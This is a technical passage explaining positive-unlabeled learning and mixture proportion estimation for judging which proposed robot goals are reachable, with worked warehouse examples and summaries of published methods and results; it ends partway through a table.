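| Assumed π | Probability that a shelf proposal is reachable | Score a goal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The scores and their order are the same in every row, and only the cut-off changes. At π = 0.3 the cut-off reaches 0.625, which is the shelves' score. A π below 0.6 would mean that some shelf proposals were also impossible, perhaps because a pallet blocked the way, and the robot's two samples do not rule this out. If the robot assumes π = 0.5, trying for a shelf is worthwhile unless the loss from a futile trip is more than five times the gain from a success. At π = 0.3, it is worthwhile unless the loss is more than the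 gain.

Since ranking does not depend on π, neither does checking it. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by how often a randomly chosen reached goal scores higher than a randomly chosen proposal, with ties counted as half. A share π of the proposals are themselves reachable, and in those comparisons the reached goal wins half the time on average. The measured rate is therefore

π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC,

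where AUC is the rate at which reachable goals outscore unreachable ones. A perfect ranking of the warehouse goals gets only 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, but a classifier with a higher measured rate always has a higher AUC. Wang and colleagues object that many PU methods instead use labeled negatives to choose their settings. A robot could not do this, since it has no such labels.

### Replacing the missing negatives

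A robot can also train a classifier f to separate reachable from unreachable goals directly. Let L⁺(P) be its average loss on reachable goals when "reachable" is the right answer, and L⁻(N) its average loss on unreachable goals when "unreachable" is the right answer. The total, called the risk, is

risk = π·L⁺(P) + (1 − π)·L⁻(N).

The robot has no sample from N. However, the mixture equation gives (1 − π)N = F − πP, so (1 − π)·L⁻(N) = L⁻(F) − π·L⁻(P). Substituting this gives the formula that Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from:

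risk = π·L⁺(P) − π·L⁻(P) + L⁻(F).

The last term is the loss from labeling every proposal impossible, and the middle term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from reachable goals. Kiryo and colleagues note that the two samples need not be independent. This helps in robotics, where the proposals influence where the robot goes and therefore what it reaches.

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. We can check the formula on four rules the warehouse robot might follow, first with the true π and then with values that are too low.

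| Rule | π = 0.6 (true) | π = 0.5 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Accept shelf A | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Accept both shelves | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Accept everything | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With the true π, the formula gives each rule's actual error rate without any labeled negatives. With 0.5, the estimated error rates are wrong, but the best rule still ranks first. With 0.3, three rules tie, and with 0.2, the robot would choose to refuse every goal.

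The tie at 0.3 follows from a general result by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014). If the true prior is π and the learner uses π′, reachable goals enter the risk with weight 2π′ − π instead of π. This weight is zero when π′ is half of π, so the learner then gains nothing by accepting reachable goals. Above that point, using π′ has the same effect as training with full labels on a population whose prior is

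(2π′ − π)/(2π′ − 2π + 1).

Errors in the prior therefore do less harm when most proposals are reachable. For the sword-and-shield generator, whose class prior is near 0.92, a guess of 0.8 has the effect of a prior of about 0.89. If the class prior were only 0.1, a guess of 0.05 would already make the classifier useless.

If the losses for the two possible answers always add up to 1, the formula shortens to 2π·L⁺(P) + L⁻(F) − π. The hinge loss, a standard choice in classification, lacks this property, so using it in the shortened formula adds a spurious penalty that grows with π. When du Plessis and colleagues separated handwritten zeros from sevens with π = 0.9, the classifier trained with the hinge loss accepted everything and so had an error rate of 9.92%, compared with 1.78% for a loss with the required property. Keeping all three terms of the longer formula also avoids the penalty.

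### Why flexible networks drive the estimate below zero

The estimated risk can be negative, even though the true risk can't, because the estimate subtracts one finite-sample average from another. Suppose each goal is a camera image and no two images are identical. A large network can memorize its training data, accepting every reached image and rejecting every proposed one, even when both show shelf A. On the training data, L⁺(P) is then 0, L⁻(P) is 1 and L⁻(F) is 0, so the estimated risk is −0.6, an error rate of minus 60%. A network that correctly accepted both shelves would have an estimated risk of 0, so training favors the one that memorized, although it has learned nothing about new images. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely as the network grows more confident about the reached images.

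Kiryo and colleagues stop this by putting a floor under the part of the formula that stands in for the negatives:

risk = π·L⁺(P) + max{0, L⁻(F) − π·L⁻(P)}.

In the camera example, the floor raises the memorizing network's estimate from −0.6 to 0, which only ties it with the correct network. Their training procedure therefore also checks the difference L⁻(F) − π·L⁻(P) on each small batch of data. When the difference falls below a set tolerance, the next training step changes the network to raise it.

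They illustrated the problem by separating even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With a simple linear model, the corrected and uncorrected versions behaved identically. With a neural network, the uncorrected risk fell below zero on the training data but did not improve on new digits. The corrected version ended with the lowest risk on new digits, lower even than a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits.

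The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average, since it raises some values and lowers none. For a fixed classifier whose loss on the negatives stays above some positive level, this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

Kiryo and colleagues also tested the method with priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one. Guessing too low generally hurt more than guessing too high, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the highest value gave the best result. They attribute this to a larger prior triggering the correction more often, which counteracts memorization. A designer who is unsure of π may therefore do better to guess high, though this means accepting some more impossible goals.

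A designer could instead build some impossible tasks and label them. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error bounds that indicates how many would be needed. With n_P positives, n_F unlabeled examples and n_N labeled negatives, PU learning has the better bound when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_F < (1 − π)/√n_N.

With 1,000 reached goals, 10,000 proposals and π = 0.6, the left side is about 0.029, and the inequality holds for up to 190 labeled negatives. By this measure, a few hundred impossible tasks would help more than 10,000 unlabeled proposals, but only if they resemble the impossible goals that people actually propose, because the comparison assumes that the labeled negatives come from N.

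*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) keeps the floor and adapts it to samples in which one class is much rarer and some positives are hard to tell from negatives. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, replace the floor by treating unlabeled examples as negatives but ignoring the share π with the highest loss in each pass through the data. In the warehouse, training would ignore the 60 of every 100 proposals that the network rates most reachable, so it would not push the network to memorize them as impossible.

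Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods and found no overall winner. How they handled the sampling often mattered more than which method they used. In one test on CIFAR-10, they drew a single sample and did not put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled data. The uncorrected formula classified 80.2% of new images correctly, and the version with the floor 82.0%. When they put the positives back, the figures were 85.9% and 85.5%, and the method of Garg and colleagues scored 85.5%. The floor gave no advantage in this second case, perhaps because Wang and colleagues picked the best version of each network from several stages of training, which also limits memorization.

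### Accepting as few proposals as possible

All of these methods need π to decide which goals to accept. The rule in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2002) does not need π. Among the hypotheses that accept every reached goal, it picks one that accepts the fewest proposals.

To see why this works, we can write the error rate as

error = (share of proposals accepted) − π + 2π·(share of reachable goals rejected).

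A hypothesis that accepts every goal in a large sample of reached goals probably rejects few reachable ones, so the last term is close to zero. The error is then the share of proposals accepted minus π. The robot doesn't know π, but π is the same for every hypothesis, so the one that accepts the fewest proposals also has the smallest error.

In the warehouse, reached goals alone left two candidates, either the two shelves or the two shelves and the locked room. The first accepts 60 of every 100 proposals and the second accepts all 100, so the rule selects the first. Similarly, in the 15-puzzle, once the learner's closure covers the reachable half of the arrangements, a single proposal from outside that half is enough for the rule to select the half over the set of all arrangements.

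The guarantee requires that the correct set of reachable goals be among the hypotheses and that the reached goals be a fair sample from P. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, restate the theorem for a hypothesis class of VC dimension d. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of reached goals and a number of proposals that each grow as

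(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that no method can succeed with many fewer reached goals. They also show that when the closure rule needs an unlimited number of reached goals, as with half-planes, the number of proposals must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, no matter how many goals the robot has reached.

A robot can also choose which goals to attempt. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David study a learner that picks examples and asks for their labels, but gets an answer only if the example is positive, and then only with probability ω. This matches a robot that succeeds at every reachable goal with probability ω. Their algorithm asks only about examples on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. If it knows π, it first discards hypotheses that accept a share of the unlabeled sample noticeably larger than π. If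 it doesn't know π, it starts with an upper limit of 1 on that share and lowers the limit whenever too few of its requests get an answer. With a known π, the number of requests grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and in proportion to 1/ω, so a robot that succeeds half as often needs about twice as many attempts.

### When π becomes necessary again

The rule can fail badly if no hypothesis is exactly right. Suppose every proposal is for the storeroom and doesn't specify whether it is open. If the robot has got in once, the rule must accept all of these proposals, even if the room is closed on 90% of the trips. A single false arrival reported by a faulty sensor can have the same effect.

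Mansouri and Ben-David use an example of this form to show that no other rule can avoid the difficulty. In one case the storeroom is open for 60% of the proposals, and in the other it is open for 40%. Every reached goal and every proposal is "storeroom" in both cases, so the robot's data are identical. If it accepts, it is wrong 60% of the time in the second case, and if it refuses, it is wrong 60% of the time in the first. The better choice is wrong 40% of the time, so the robot's error can be 1.5 times the best possible one. In general the factor is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller, which is 9 when π is 0.9 or 0.1. They give a learner that comes close to this factor without knowing π, and prove that no such learner can guarantee a smaller one. Knowing π would let the robot tell the two cases apart, but knowing the best hypothesis's error rate would not, because it is 40%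 in both.

To handle noisy data, Liu and colleagues proposed a softer version that accepts at least a chosen share of the reached goals instead of all of them. They admit that this share is not easy to choose well. It replaces π as something that has to be known in advance.

A very large hypothesis class is more likely to contain the right answer, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the class includes every possible set of goals, the hypothesis that accepts the fewest proposals is the list of goals the robot has already reached. That hypothesis is harmless with three warehouse goals, but with camera images it rejects almost every new picture of a shelf. The designer therefore needs a class large enough to contain the right answer, with a VC dimension small enough for the available data.

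The rule tolerates some bias in the reached goals. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that it still works if, for every set of goals on which two hypotheses disagree, the set's share of the reached goals is at least r times what it would be without bias. The robot then needs roughly 1/r times as many reached goals. A robot that has only ever reached shelf A does not meet this condition for any r above zero.

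## Estimating what share of proposed goals is reachable

Finding π from the reached goals and the proposals is what statisticians call mixture proportion estimation, which means estimating how much of a mixture (the proposals) consists of one component (the reachable goals). Even unlimited data can't determine π without further assumptions.

Suppose pallets sometimes block the aisle to both shelves, making a quarter of shelf proposals impossible, and nothing in a proposal shows whether the aisle is blocked. This makes another 15% of all proposals unreachable, so π falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The robot still reaches shelf A twice as often as shelf B, and people still propose the same goals.

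| | Aisle always clear | Aisle sometimes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goals (A, B, locked room) | 67%, 33%, 0% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| Proposed goals | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| Unreachable proposals | 0%, 0%, 100% | 18%, 9%, 73% |
| π | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The robot observes only the first two rows, which are the same in both warehouses. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, give the general form of this construction. For any δ between 0 and π,

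F = (π − δ)P + (1 − π + δ)N′, where N′ = ((1 − π)N + δP)/(1 − π + δ).

N′ is a weighted average of N and P, so it is a probability distribution, and the share π − δ fits the samples as well as π does.

### The largest share that fits

The shares that fit the samples have an upper limit. If a share κ of the proposals are reachable, then removing κP from F must not leave a negative amount of any goal. At κ = 0.7, for example, reachable trips to shelf A would make up 0.7 × 2/3, or 47% of all proposals, but only 40% of proposals are for shelf A. In general κ can be at most F(S)/P(S) for every set of goals S that the robot sometimes reaches. The largest share that fits is therefore

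κ* = inf F(S)/P(S),

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that the ratio takes or approaches. In the warehouse the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 2/3 = 0.6 for shelf A and 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6 for shelf B, so κ* is 0.6.

To see when κ* equals π, we can substitute the mixture equation for F:

κ* = inf (πP + (1 − π)N)/P = π + (1 − π)β, where β = inf N(S)/P(S).

By the same argument as before, β is the largest share of P that N could contain. If N is not a mixture containing P, then β is zero and κ* = π. This condition, called irreducibility, makes π identifiable because κ* depends only on the two distributions the robot observes.

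Irreducibility fails when the aisle is blocked, because 15% of all proposals are for a blocked shelf, and these unreachable proposals are divided between A and B just as the reachable ones are. So β = 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27, and κ* = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.27 = 0.6. Yao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (2020) that all the popular estimators that make no assumption about the shape of the distributions estimate κ*. These estimators therefore overestimate π by (1 − π)β, which is 0.15 here, even with unlimited data.

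Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that π/κ* is the highest probability of being reachable for any kind of goal. In the blocked-aisle example, this is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. A robot that mistakenly uses κ* as its estimate of π sets this probability to 1, so it treats every shelf proposal as certainly reachable. It will set out for a shelf no matter how large the loss from failure is, although the trip is worthwhile only if that loss is less than three times the gain from success.

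A wrong estimate can also be worse than no estimate. Mansouri and Ben-David show that, for large samples, the error of a learner that uses an estimate π̂ of the true share π is at most the best possible error times the larger of (2π̂ − π)/π and π/(2π̂ − π). With π = 0.45 and π̂ = 0.6, this factor is 1.67. For the same π, the factor is 1.22 for their learner that needs no estimate.

Hidden obstacles don't bias the estimate as long as at least one kind of goal is never blocked. Suppose that 40% of proposed goals are shelf A, 20% are shelf B and the rest are impossible, and that pallets block half the trips to shelf B but none to shelf A. Then π is 0.5, and 80% of the reached goals are shelf A. The ratio F/P is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for shelf A and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for shelf B. The smallest ratio gives κ* = 0.5, which equals π. The formula π · P/F also gives the correct probability of reaching shelf B, 0.5.

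### What the conditions demand of goals

Researchers have used several conditions to identify π, listed here from the strongest to the weakest.

| Condition | What it demands | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports | no kind of goal is sometimes reachable and sometimes not | the aisle is always clear |
| Anchor set | at least one kind of proposed goal is always reachable | only the way to shelf B is ever blocked |
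| Irreducibility | some kinds of goal come as close as we like to being always reachable | blockages become ever rarer toward one end of the building |
| Known ceiling | the designer knows how often some kind of goal is reachable | both shelves are open for three proposals in four |

The supports are separate only if the description of a goal includes everything that determines whether it is reachable, which for a robot includes its starting state. If a camera shows the aisle whenever a proposal comes in, "shelf A with a clear aisle" and "shelf A with a blocked aisle" become different kinds of goal. The first makes up 30% of proposals and two thirds of reached goals, so κ* falls from 0.6 to the correct 0.45.

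An anchor set is a set of goals with P(S) above zero and N(S) equal to zero. Sanderson and Scott consider this kind of condition reasonable for many classification problems. In handwriting, for instance, every digit has some examples that nobody could mistake for another digit. For a robot, the equivalent might be a shelf right beside the dock.

Irreducibility can hold without an anchor set. Suppose goals lie along a corridor, and x is a goal's position in meters east of the dock. The reachable goals follow a bell curve centered at −1 and the unreachable ones a bell curve centered at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio N/P is e^(2x), which is 0.14 at one meter west of the dock and 0.0025 at three meters west. It keeps approaching zero farther west but never reaches it.

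For two bell curves with different centers, irreducibility holds if the reachable curve is at least as wide as the unreachable one. Doubling the standard deviation of the unreachable goals in the corridor breaks it. N/P then never drops below 0.26, and with π = 0.6 the estimate would be 0.70. Zhu and colleagues give the physical example of a detector used to search for cesium-137, which also picks up background radiation across a wider range of energies that includes all those of the cesium. A goal sampler that draws at random from the whole description of the state space could also break irreducibility, by scattering impossible goals among the possible ones.

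The robot can't check irreducibility from its data, because the condition concerns the component that nobody has sampled. The two warehouses in the first table produce identical samples, but only one of them satisfies the condition. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) makes the same point for unlabeled mixtures in general.

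### From the ratio to an estimate

Using the lowest observed ratio as the estimate fails with finite samples. If the robot has reached some rare shelf once and nobody has proposed it in the sample, the observed ratio is zero, and so is the estimate. In 2010 Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed an estimator that allows for sampling error in each ratio. Sanderson and Scott report that it converges to κ* for any pair of distributions.

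The estimate may converge very slowly, however. If the only goals that are certain to be reachable make up a millionth of the reached goals, the robot needs millions of arrivals to see even a few of them. Since this share can be arbitrarily small, no rate of convergence holds for all distributions. Yao and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Scott that, with an anchor set, the error shrinks at the rate √(log n/n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. Garg and colleagues say that computing the 2010 estimator is infeasible in practice.

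A 2016 method by Ramaswamy and colleagues has been credited as the first practical one with a guarantee. It uses kernel embedding, which maps each example to a point in a high-dimensional space and represents a distribution by the average of its examples' points. As κ grows, the point for the remainder (F − κP)/(1 − κ) moves along a straight line. As long as κ is small enough for the remainder to be a genuine distribution, this point stays within the region that averages of examples can occupy. The method looks for the value of κ at which the line leaves that region.

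Most later methods first reduce each goal to one number, the score of a classifier trained to tell reached goals from proposals. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) prove in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* that this leaves κ* unchanged as long as the score ranks goals correctly. The ideal score, P/(P + F), is highest exactly where F/P is lowest. For example, the shelves' score of 0.625 corresponds to an F/P of 0.375/0.625 = 0.6.

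Best bin estimation, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses such a score as follows:

1. Score a set of reached goals and a set of proposals that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each cut-off, find the share of reached goals and the share of proposals that score above it.
3. Divide the second share by the first, and add a margin for sampling error that grows as the share of reached goals above the cut-off shrinks.
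4. Choose the cut-off with the lowest total, and report its ratio without the margin.

In the corridor with equally wide curves, scores rise toward the west, so each cut-off corresponds to a position. The table shows the expected ratios for π = 0.6, and the margins at 90% confidence with 10,000 reached goals and 10,000 proposals.

| Goals above the cut-off | Share of reached goals | Ratio | Margin | Total |
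|---|---|---|---|---|
| west of 0 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| west of −1 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| west of −2 | 16% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| west of −3 | 2% | 0.60 | 1.19 | 1.79 |

Of these four cut-offs, the method would choose −1 and give an estimate of about 0.62. A stricter cut-off would include fewer unreachable goals but leave too few examples to measure the ratio well. If some cut-off has reachable goals above it and no unreachable ones, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Otherwise, the estimate keeps a bias of at most (1 − π) times the ratio of N to P above the best cut-off.

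Garg and colleagues also alternate this step with the training method described earlier, which ignores the share π of proposals with the highest loss. Each new estimate of π improves the classifier, which then leaves fewer unreachable goals above the cut-off. They compared the methods by average absolute error on tasks where the true share was 0.5.

| Task | Elkan and Noto | Kernel embedding | Best bin | Best bin, alternating |
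|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, five classes against five | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Film reviews | 0.12 | not tested | 0.011 | 0.008 |

Kernel embedding does well on digits but not on photographs. Its error for dogs and cats is larger than the 0.25 average error of guessing a random number between 0 and 1. The comparison favors Elkan and Noto's method and best bin alone, because for both, Garg and colleagues stopped training when the classifier did best on labeled data. The alternating method worked without this early stopping but required a suitable network, and with a simpler one its error on the first task was 0.225.

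Another approach is to choose the κ that brings κP closest to F. This tends to overestimate π when the two classes overlap. When pallets block half the trips to shelf B and none to shelf A, κ* is 0.5, but the closest match by a common measure (the squared difference divided by F) is at κ = 0.56. At this larger value, κP exceeds F at shelf A but fits F better at shelf B. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, recommend a correction by du Plessis and others that penalizes κP wherever it exceeds F. If the penalty completely rules out exceeding F, the estimate in this example is 0.5.

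A robot that can choose its attempts could estimate its success rate instead. The learner that Mansouri and colleagues describe attempts proposals in batches, each twice the size of the last. After each batch, it keeps only the hypotheses that contain every goal it has reached and nearly agree with the smallest such hypothesis. It then attempts proposals that are reachable under every remaining hypothesis. The share of these attempts that succeed is its estimate of ω, the probability of success at a reachable goal. For 95% confidence, it continues until one batch of these attempts yields 41 successes.

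If the robot succeeds at half of these safe-looking goals and at 30% of all proposals, then π = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The blocked aisle lowers both rates by a quarter, to 0.375 and 0.225, so π is still 0.6. The method assumes that one hypothesis is exactly right, but no hypothesis about shelves and rooms can be right when the same shelf is sometimes open and sometimes blocked.

All these estimates also depend on how the robot collected its reached goals. If it has only ever reached shelf A, for example, κ* is 0.4. One reinforcement learning system fixes π at 0.5 by hand instead of estimating it.

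### False arrivals

Suppose the aisle is clear, but a faulty sensor makes 10% of reported arrivals false, all of them at the locked room. The reported arrivals are then 60% shelf A, 30% shelf B and 10% locked room. The ratio of proposals to reported arrivals is 0.67 for both shelves, so the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.67.

Jain and colleagues correct this by measuring the ratio in both directions. Let a be the largest share of the reported arrivals' distribution that the proposals could contain, here 2/3. Let b be the largest share of the proposals' distribution that the reported arrivals could contain. For the locked room the ratio of reported arrivals to proposals is 0.1/0.4, and for the shelves it is 1.5, so b is 1/4. Then

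π = a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) = 0.5/0.833 = 0.6,

and the share of reported arrivals that are genuine is (1 − b)/(1 − ab) = 0.9.

The correction works because the locked room is never reachable, so every report of it must be false. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) shows that two conditions are necessary and sufficient to identify the true distributions from two contaminated samples. For the robot, the first is that reported arrivals contain a larger share of reachable goals than the proposals do. The second is mutual irreducibility, which means that neither P nor N is a mixture containing the other. The robot thus needs some goals that are almost always reachable and others that almost never are. The paper's application is a detector that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays, where even a laboratory cannot produce a pure sample of either.

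### When no goal is sure to be reachable

If every kind of goal is sometimes blocked, the robot needs information from outside its two samples. Zhu and colleagues prove that it doesn't need much. Let A be any set of goals that the robot sometimes reaches, and let s be the highest probability of being reachable among them. Then

π = s · inf F(S)/P(S), over sets S within A.

When s = 1 and A contains every goal the robot reaches, this is the earlier result under irreducibility. But A can also be a single kind of goal. If someone inspects the aisle for a sample of shelf A proposals and finds it clear three times in four, then π = 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, with no further inspection needed.

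To use this with existing estimators, Zhu and colleagues resample the proposals. They keep each one with a probability at least as high as its chance of being reachable, estimate the largest share of the remaining proposals that could be reachable, and multiply by the fraction kept. In the warehouse, they would discard a quarter of the shelf A proposals at random, leaving 90% of all proposals. Shelf A then makes up a third of the remaining proposals, so its ratio is 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 0.5, which is lower than the ratio for shelf B. Multiplying by 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.45.

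The designer can safely set the upper limit too high. If the inspector knows only that shelf A is open at most 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.54, which is closer to 0.45 than 0.6 is. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, any valid upper limit gives an estimate between π and κ*.

Yao and colleagues tried to estimate the share without outside information. Their method, regrouping, moves some unreachable goals that closely resemble reachable ones into the reached sample, so that the remaining unreachable goals satisfy irreducibility. In theory this reduces the bias when irreducibility fails and changes nothing when it holds. But nobody can tell which goals are unreachable, so in practice the method copies the 10% of proposals that look most reachable into the reached sample. If these are all for shelf A, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.57, which is an improvement if the aisle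 is sometimes blocked but a new error if it is always clear. Any method that uses only the two samples has this problem, because it must give the same answer in both warehouses.

Zhu and colleagues compared regrouping and resampling in ten tests in which irreducibility failed, using four existing estimators in each. Resampling had the smallest average error in 37 of the 40 comparisons. In the cesium test, the error of the kernel method was 0.163 on its own, 0.076 with regrouping and 0.042 with resampling. For another estimator, regrouping increased the error from 0.045 to 0.117, while resampling cut it to 0.013. Resampling had an advantage in these tests because it used knowledge of nuclear physics or some extra labeled data. A warehouse designer would have to get equivalent information by inspecting aisles.

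### Independent features

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with an assumption that, for the robot's two samples, means two features of a goal are independent among the unreachable goals. If we subtract too little of P from F, the remainder still mixes reachable and unreachable goals, which usually makes the features correlated. If we subtract too much, the correlation typically changes sign. The correlation is zero when the remainder is exactly N.

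Suppose the robot records whether each proposed goal is on a low shelf and whether the request came in the daytime. Among reachable goals, 80% are low and 80% are daytime requests. Among unreachable goals, both figures are 40%. The two features are independent within each class, and π is 0.45. No combination of these features guarantees that a goal is reachable. Even low daytime goals are reachable only 77% of the time, and κ* is 0.59.

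| Assumed κ | Low daytime goals in the remainder | Share expected if the features are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.59 | 0% | 7% |

The two columns agree at the true value. The equation for κ is quadratic and can have a second solution, so Hirose and colleagues suggest restricting the search to a plausible range or repeating it with different functions of the features.

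They tested the method on artificial data and three standard datasets, after moving 20% of the positives into the negative class to break irreducibility. Its average error ranged from 0.013 to 0.053 and was lower than that of three established estimators on all four datasets. However, they had also resampled the features to make them independent. For a more realistic test, they searched unaltered data for pairs of features that were independent within the negative class. They found 88 or 86 pairs in breast cancer records, depending on which class they treated as negative, but only 4 or 2 in measurements of dry beans. Average errors on these pairs ranged from 0.018 to 0.050. The search for pairs used labels, which the robot doesn't have.

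Unlike irreducibility, independence can be tested without labels. Hirose and colleagues first estimate the mixture proportions and then check whether any dependence remains between the features. In their simulations, with 2,000 examples in each sample, the test rejected independence 4% of the time when it was true and 99% of the time when the features had a correlation of 0.2. With 500 examples, it detected this correlation only 57% of the time. The test needs features with more than two values each, because with two yes-or-no features, some κ usually removes the correlation whether or not the features are independent.

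Kanamori and colleagues extend the idea to learners that have no clean sample of any class, only several samples that mix the classes in different proportions. For a robot, each sample might be the goals proposed by one user, with some users proposing impossible goals more often than others. If each class has at least one pair of independent features, and some further conditions hold, the learner can identify every class from the mixtures.

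Whether independence is plausible depends on why goals are impossible. If a pillar blocks the middle of a room, the two coordinates of the blocked positions are independent when the pillar is square and aligned with the walls, but not when it is L-shaped.

### An assumed curve

Ecologists have argued over the same problem. They often have records of where people saw a species and a map of all the sites, but no reliable records of where it is absent. Their counterpart to π is prevalence, the share of sites that the species occupies. In 2012 Royle and colleagues argued that they could estimate prevalence from such data by assuming that the probability of occupation follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of features such as altitude. Hastie and Fithian replied in 2013 that the estimate was unreliable because it depended on the assumed curve to identify prevalence.

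The robot's two samples determine only the ratio of each goal's probability of being reachable to π, the share of proposed goals that are reachable. Doubling π and all the probabilities together therefore changes nothing the robot can observe. If we assume that the probability is a logistic function of distance, π is identified, because twice a logistic curve is not another logistic curve. An exponential curve would leave π unidentified, since doubling it gives another exponential curve.

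Even when the logistic assumption is correct, it may provide very little information about π. One logistic curve gives probabilities of 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.67% at three distances, and another gives 1.8%, 0.67% and 0.25%. Relative to the nearest goal, the first curve's probabilities fall to 38% and 14% at the two farther distances, and the second's fall to 37% and 14%. The robot would need a great deal of data to distinguish the curves, although the first implies a π more than two and a half times as high.

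The logistic assumption also fails with the blocked aisle. If nearby goals are reachable 75% of the time and distant ones less often, the true curve levels off at 0.75. A logistic curve that changes with distance can level off only near 0 or 1, so the fitted curve tends to give nearby goals a probability close to 1.

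## Reached goals are a biased sample of the reachable ones

Most of the estimates so far rely on SCAR, the assumption that every reachable proposal is equally likely to appear among the reached goals. A robot's log is unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because the robot's policy determines what gets into the log.

Suppose the aisle is always clear and the robot receives 100 proposals in the usual proportions. It reaches shelf A on 36 of 40 trips, shelf B on 4 of 20 and the locked room on none of 40. Of its 40 arrivals, 90% are at shelf A and 10% at shelf B, whereas under SCAR we would expect 67% and 33%. The propensity, meaning the probability that the robot reaches a goal if it is reachable, is 0.9 for shelf A and 0.2 for shelf B.

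### How the policy shapes the log

SCAR would require a policy that is equally good at every reachable goal. But a policy's strengths depend on its rewards and training algorithm as well as on the world. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a video game for testing agents, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on nine floors. In early experiments, every achievement gave the same reward. The agent usually died soon after it entered the dungeons, so it learned to stay out of them. The researchers then set higher rewards for harder achievements. The dungeons were reachable under both reward schemes, but the agent had more incentive to enter them under the second.

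Which goals an agent reaches also depends on its algorithm. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turns Craftax into a test with 512 goals, such as holding a certain number of items or standing next to a certain creature. Its method, LEO, updates a network's estimates for all goals after every step, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. An agent with only an ordinary goal-conditioned network never managed to hold one piece of coal, but Dual LEO, which combines the two networks, learned to do it in the same game.

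Easy goals also fill more of the log than hard ones. After a billion steps in the full game, Dual LEO succeeded at holding one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, two pieces in 23%, three in 7% and four in 1%. If a user proposed these four goals equally often, 65% of the successes would be for one piece and about 1% for four.

Some reachable goals have a propensity of zero. A robot that always turns right never reaches a shelf on the left, and hindsight relabeling doesn't help, because it only adds goals from places the robot has been. The training schedule can also keep a reachable goal out of the log. In their main experiments, the 2026 team told the agent to pursue only goals it had already observed, so it got no practice at the others. They had good reason to do this, since every method did much worse in the full game when they drew from all 512 goals.

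### Why the estimated share comes out too low

Let Q be the distribution of the reached goals, e(g) the propensity of goal g, and c the average propensity over all reachable proposals, which is 40/60 = 2/3 in the warehouse. A short derivation in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives

Q(g) = P(g) · e(g)/c.

The robot can compare the proposals only with Q, so its estimate of κ*, the largest share of reachable proposals that fits its data, is now the lowest value of F/Q. The ratio is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for shelf A and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for shelf B, so the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.44.

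When no kind of goal is sometimes reachable and sometimes not, this bias can only lower κ*. Every reachable goal then has F(g) = πP(g), so F/Q equals πc/e(g), which is lowest where the propensity is highest:

κ* = π · c/e_max.

An average can't exceed the maximum, so κ* is at most π. A failure of irreducibility instead pushes κ* above π.

| What the robot uses | Shelf A | Shelf B | Locked room |
|---|---|---|---|
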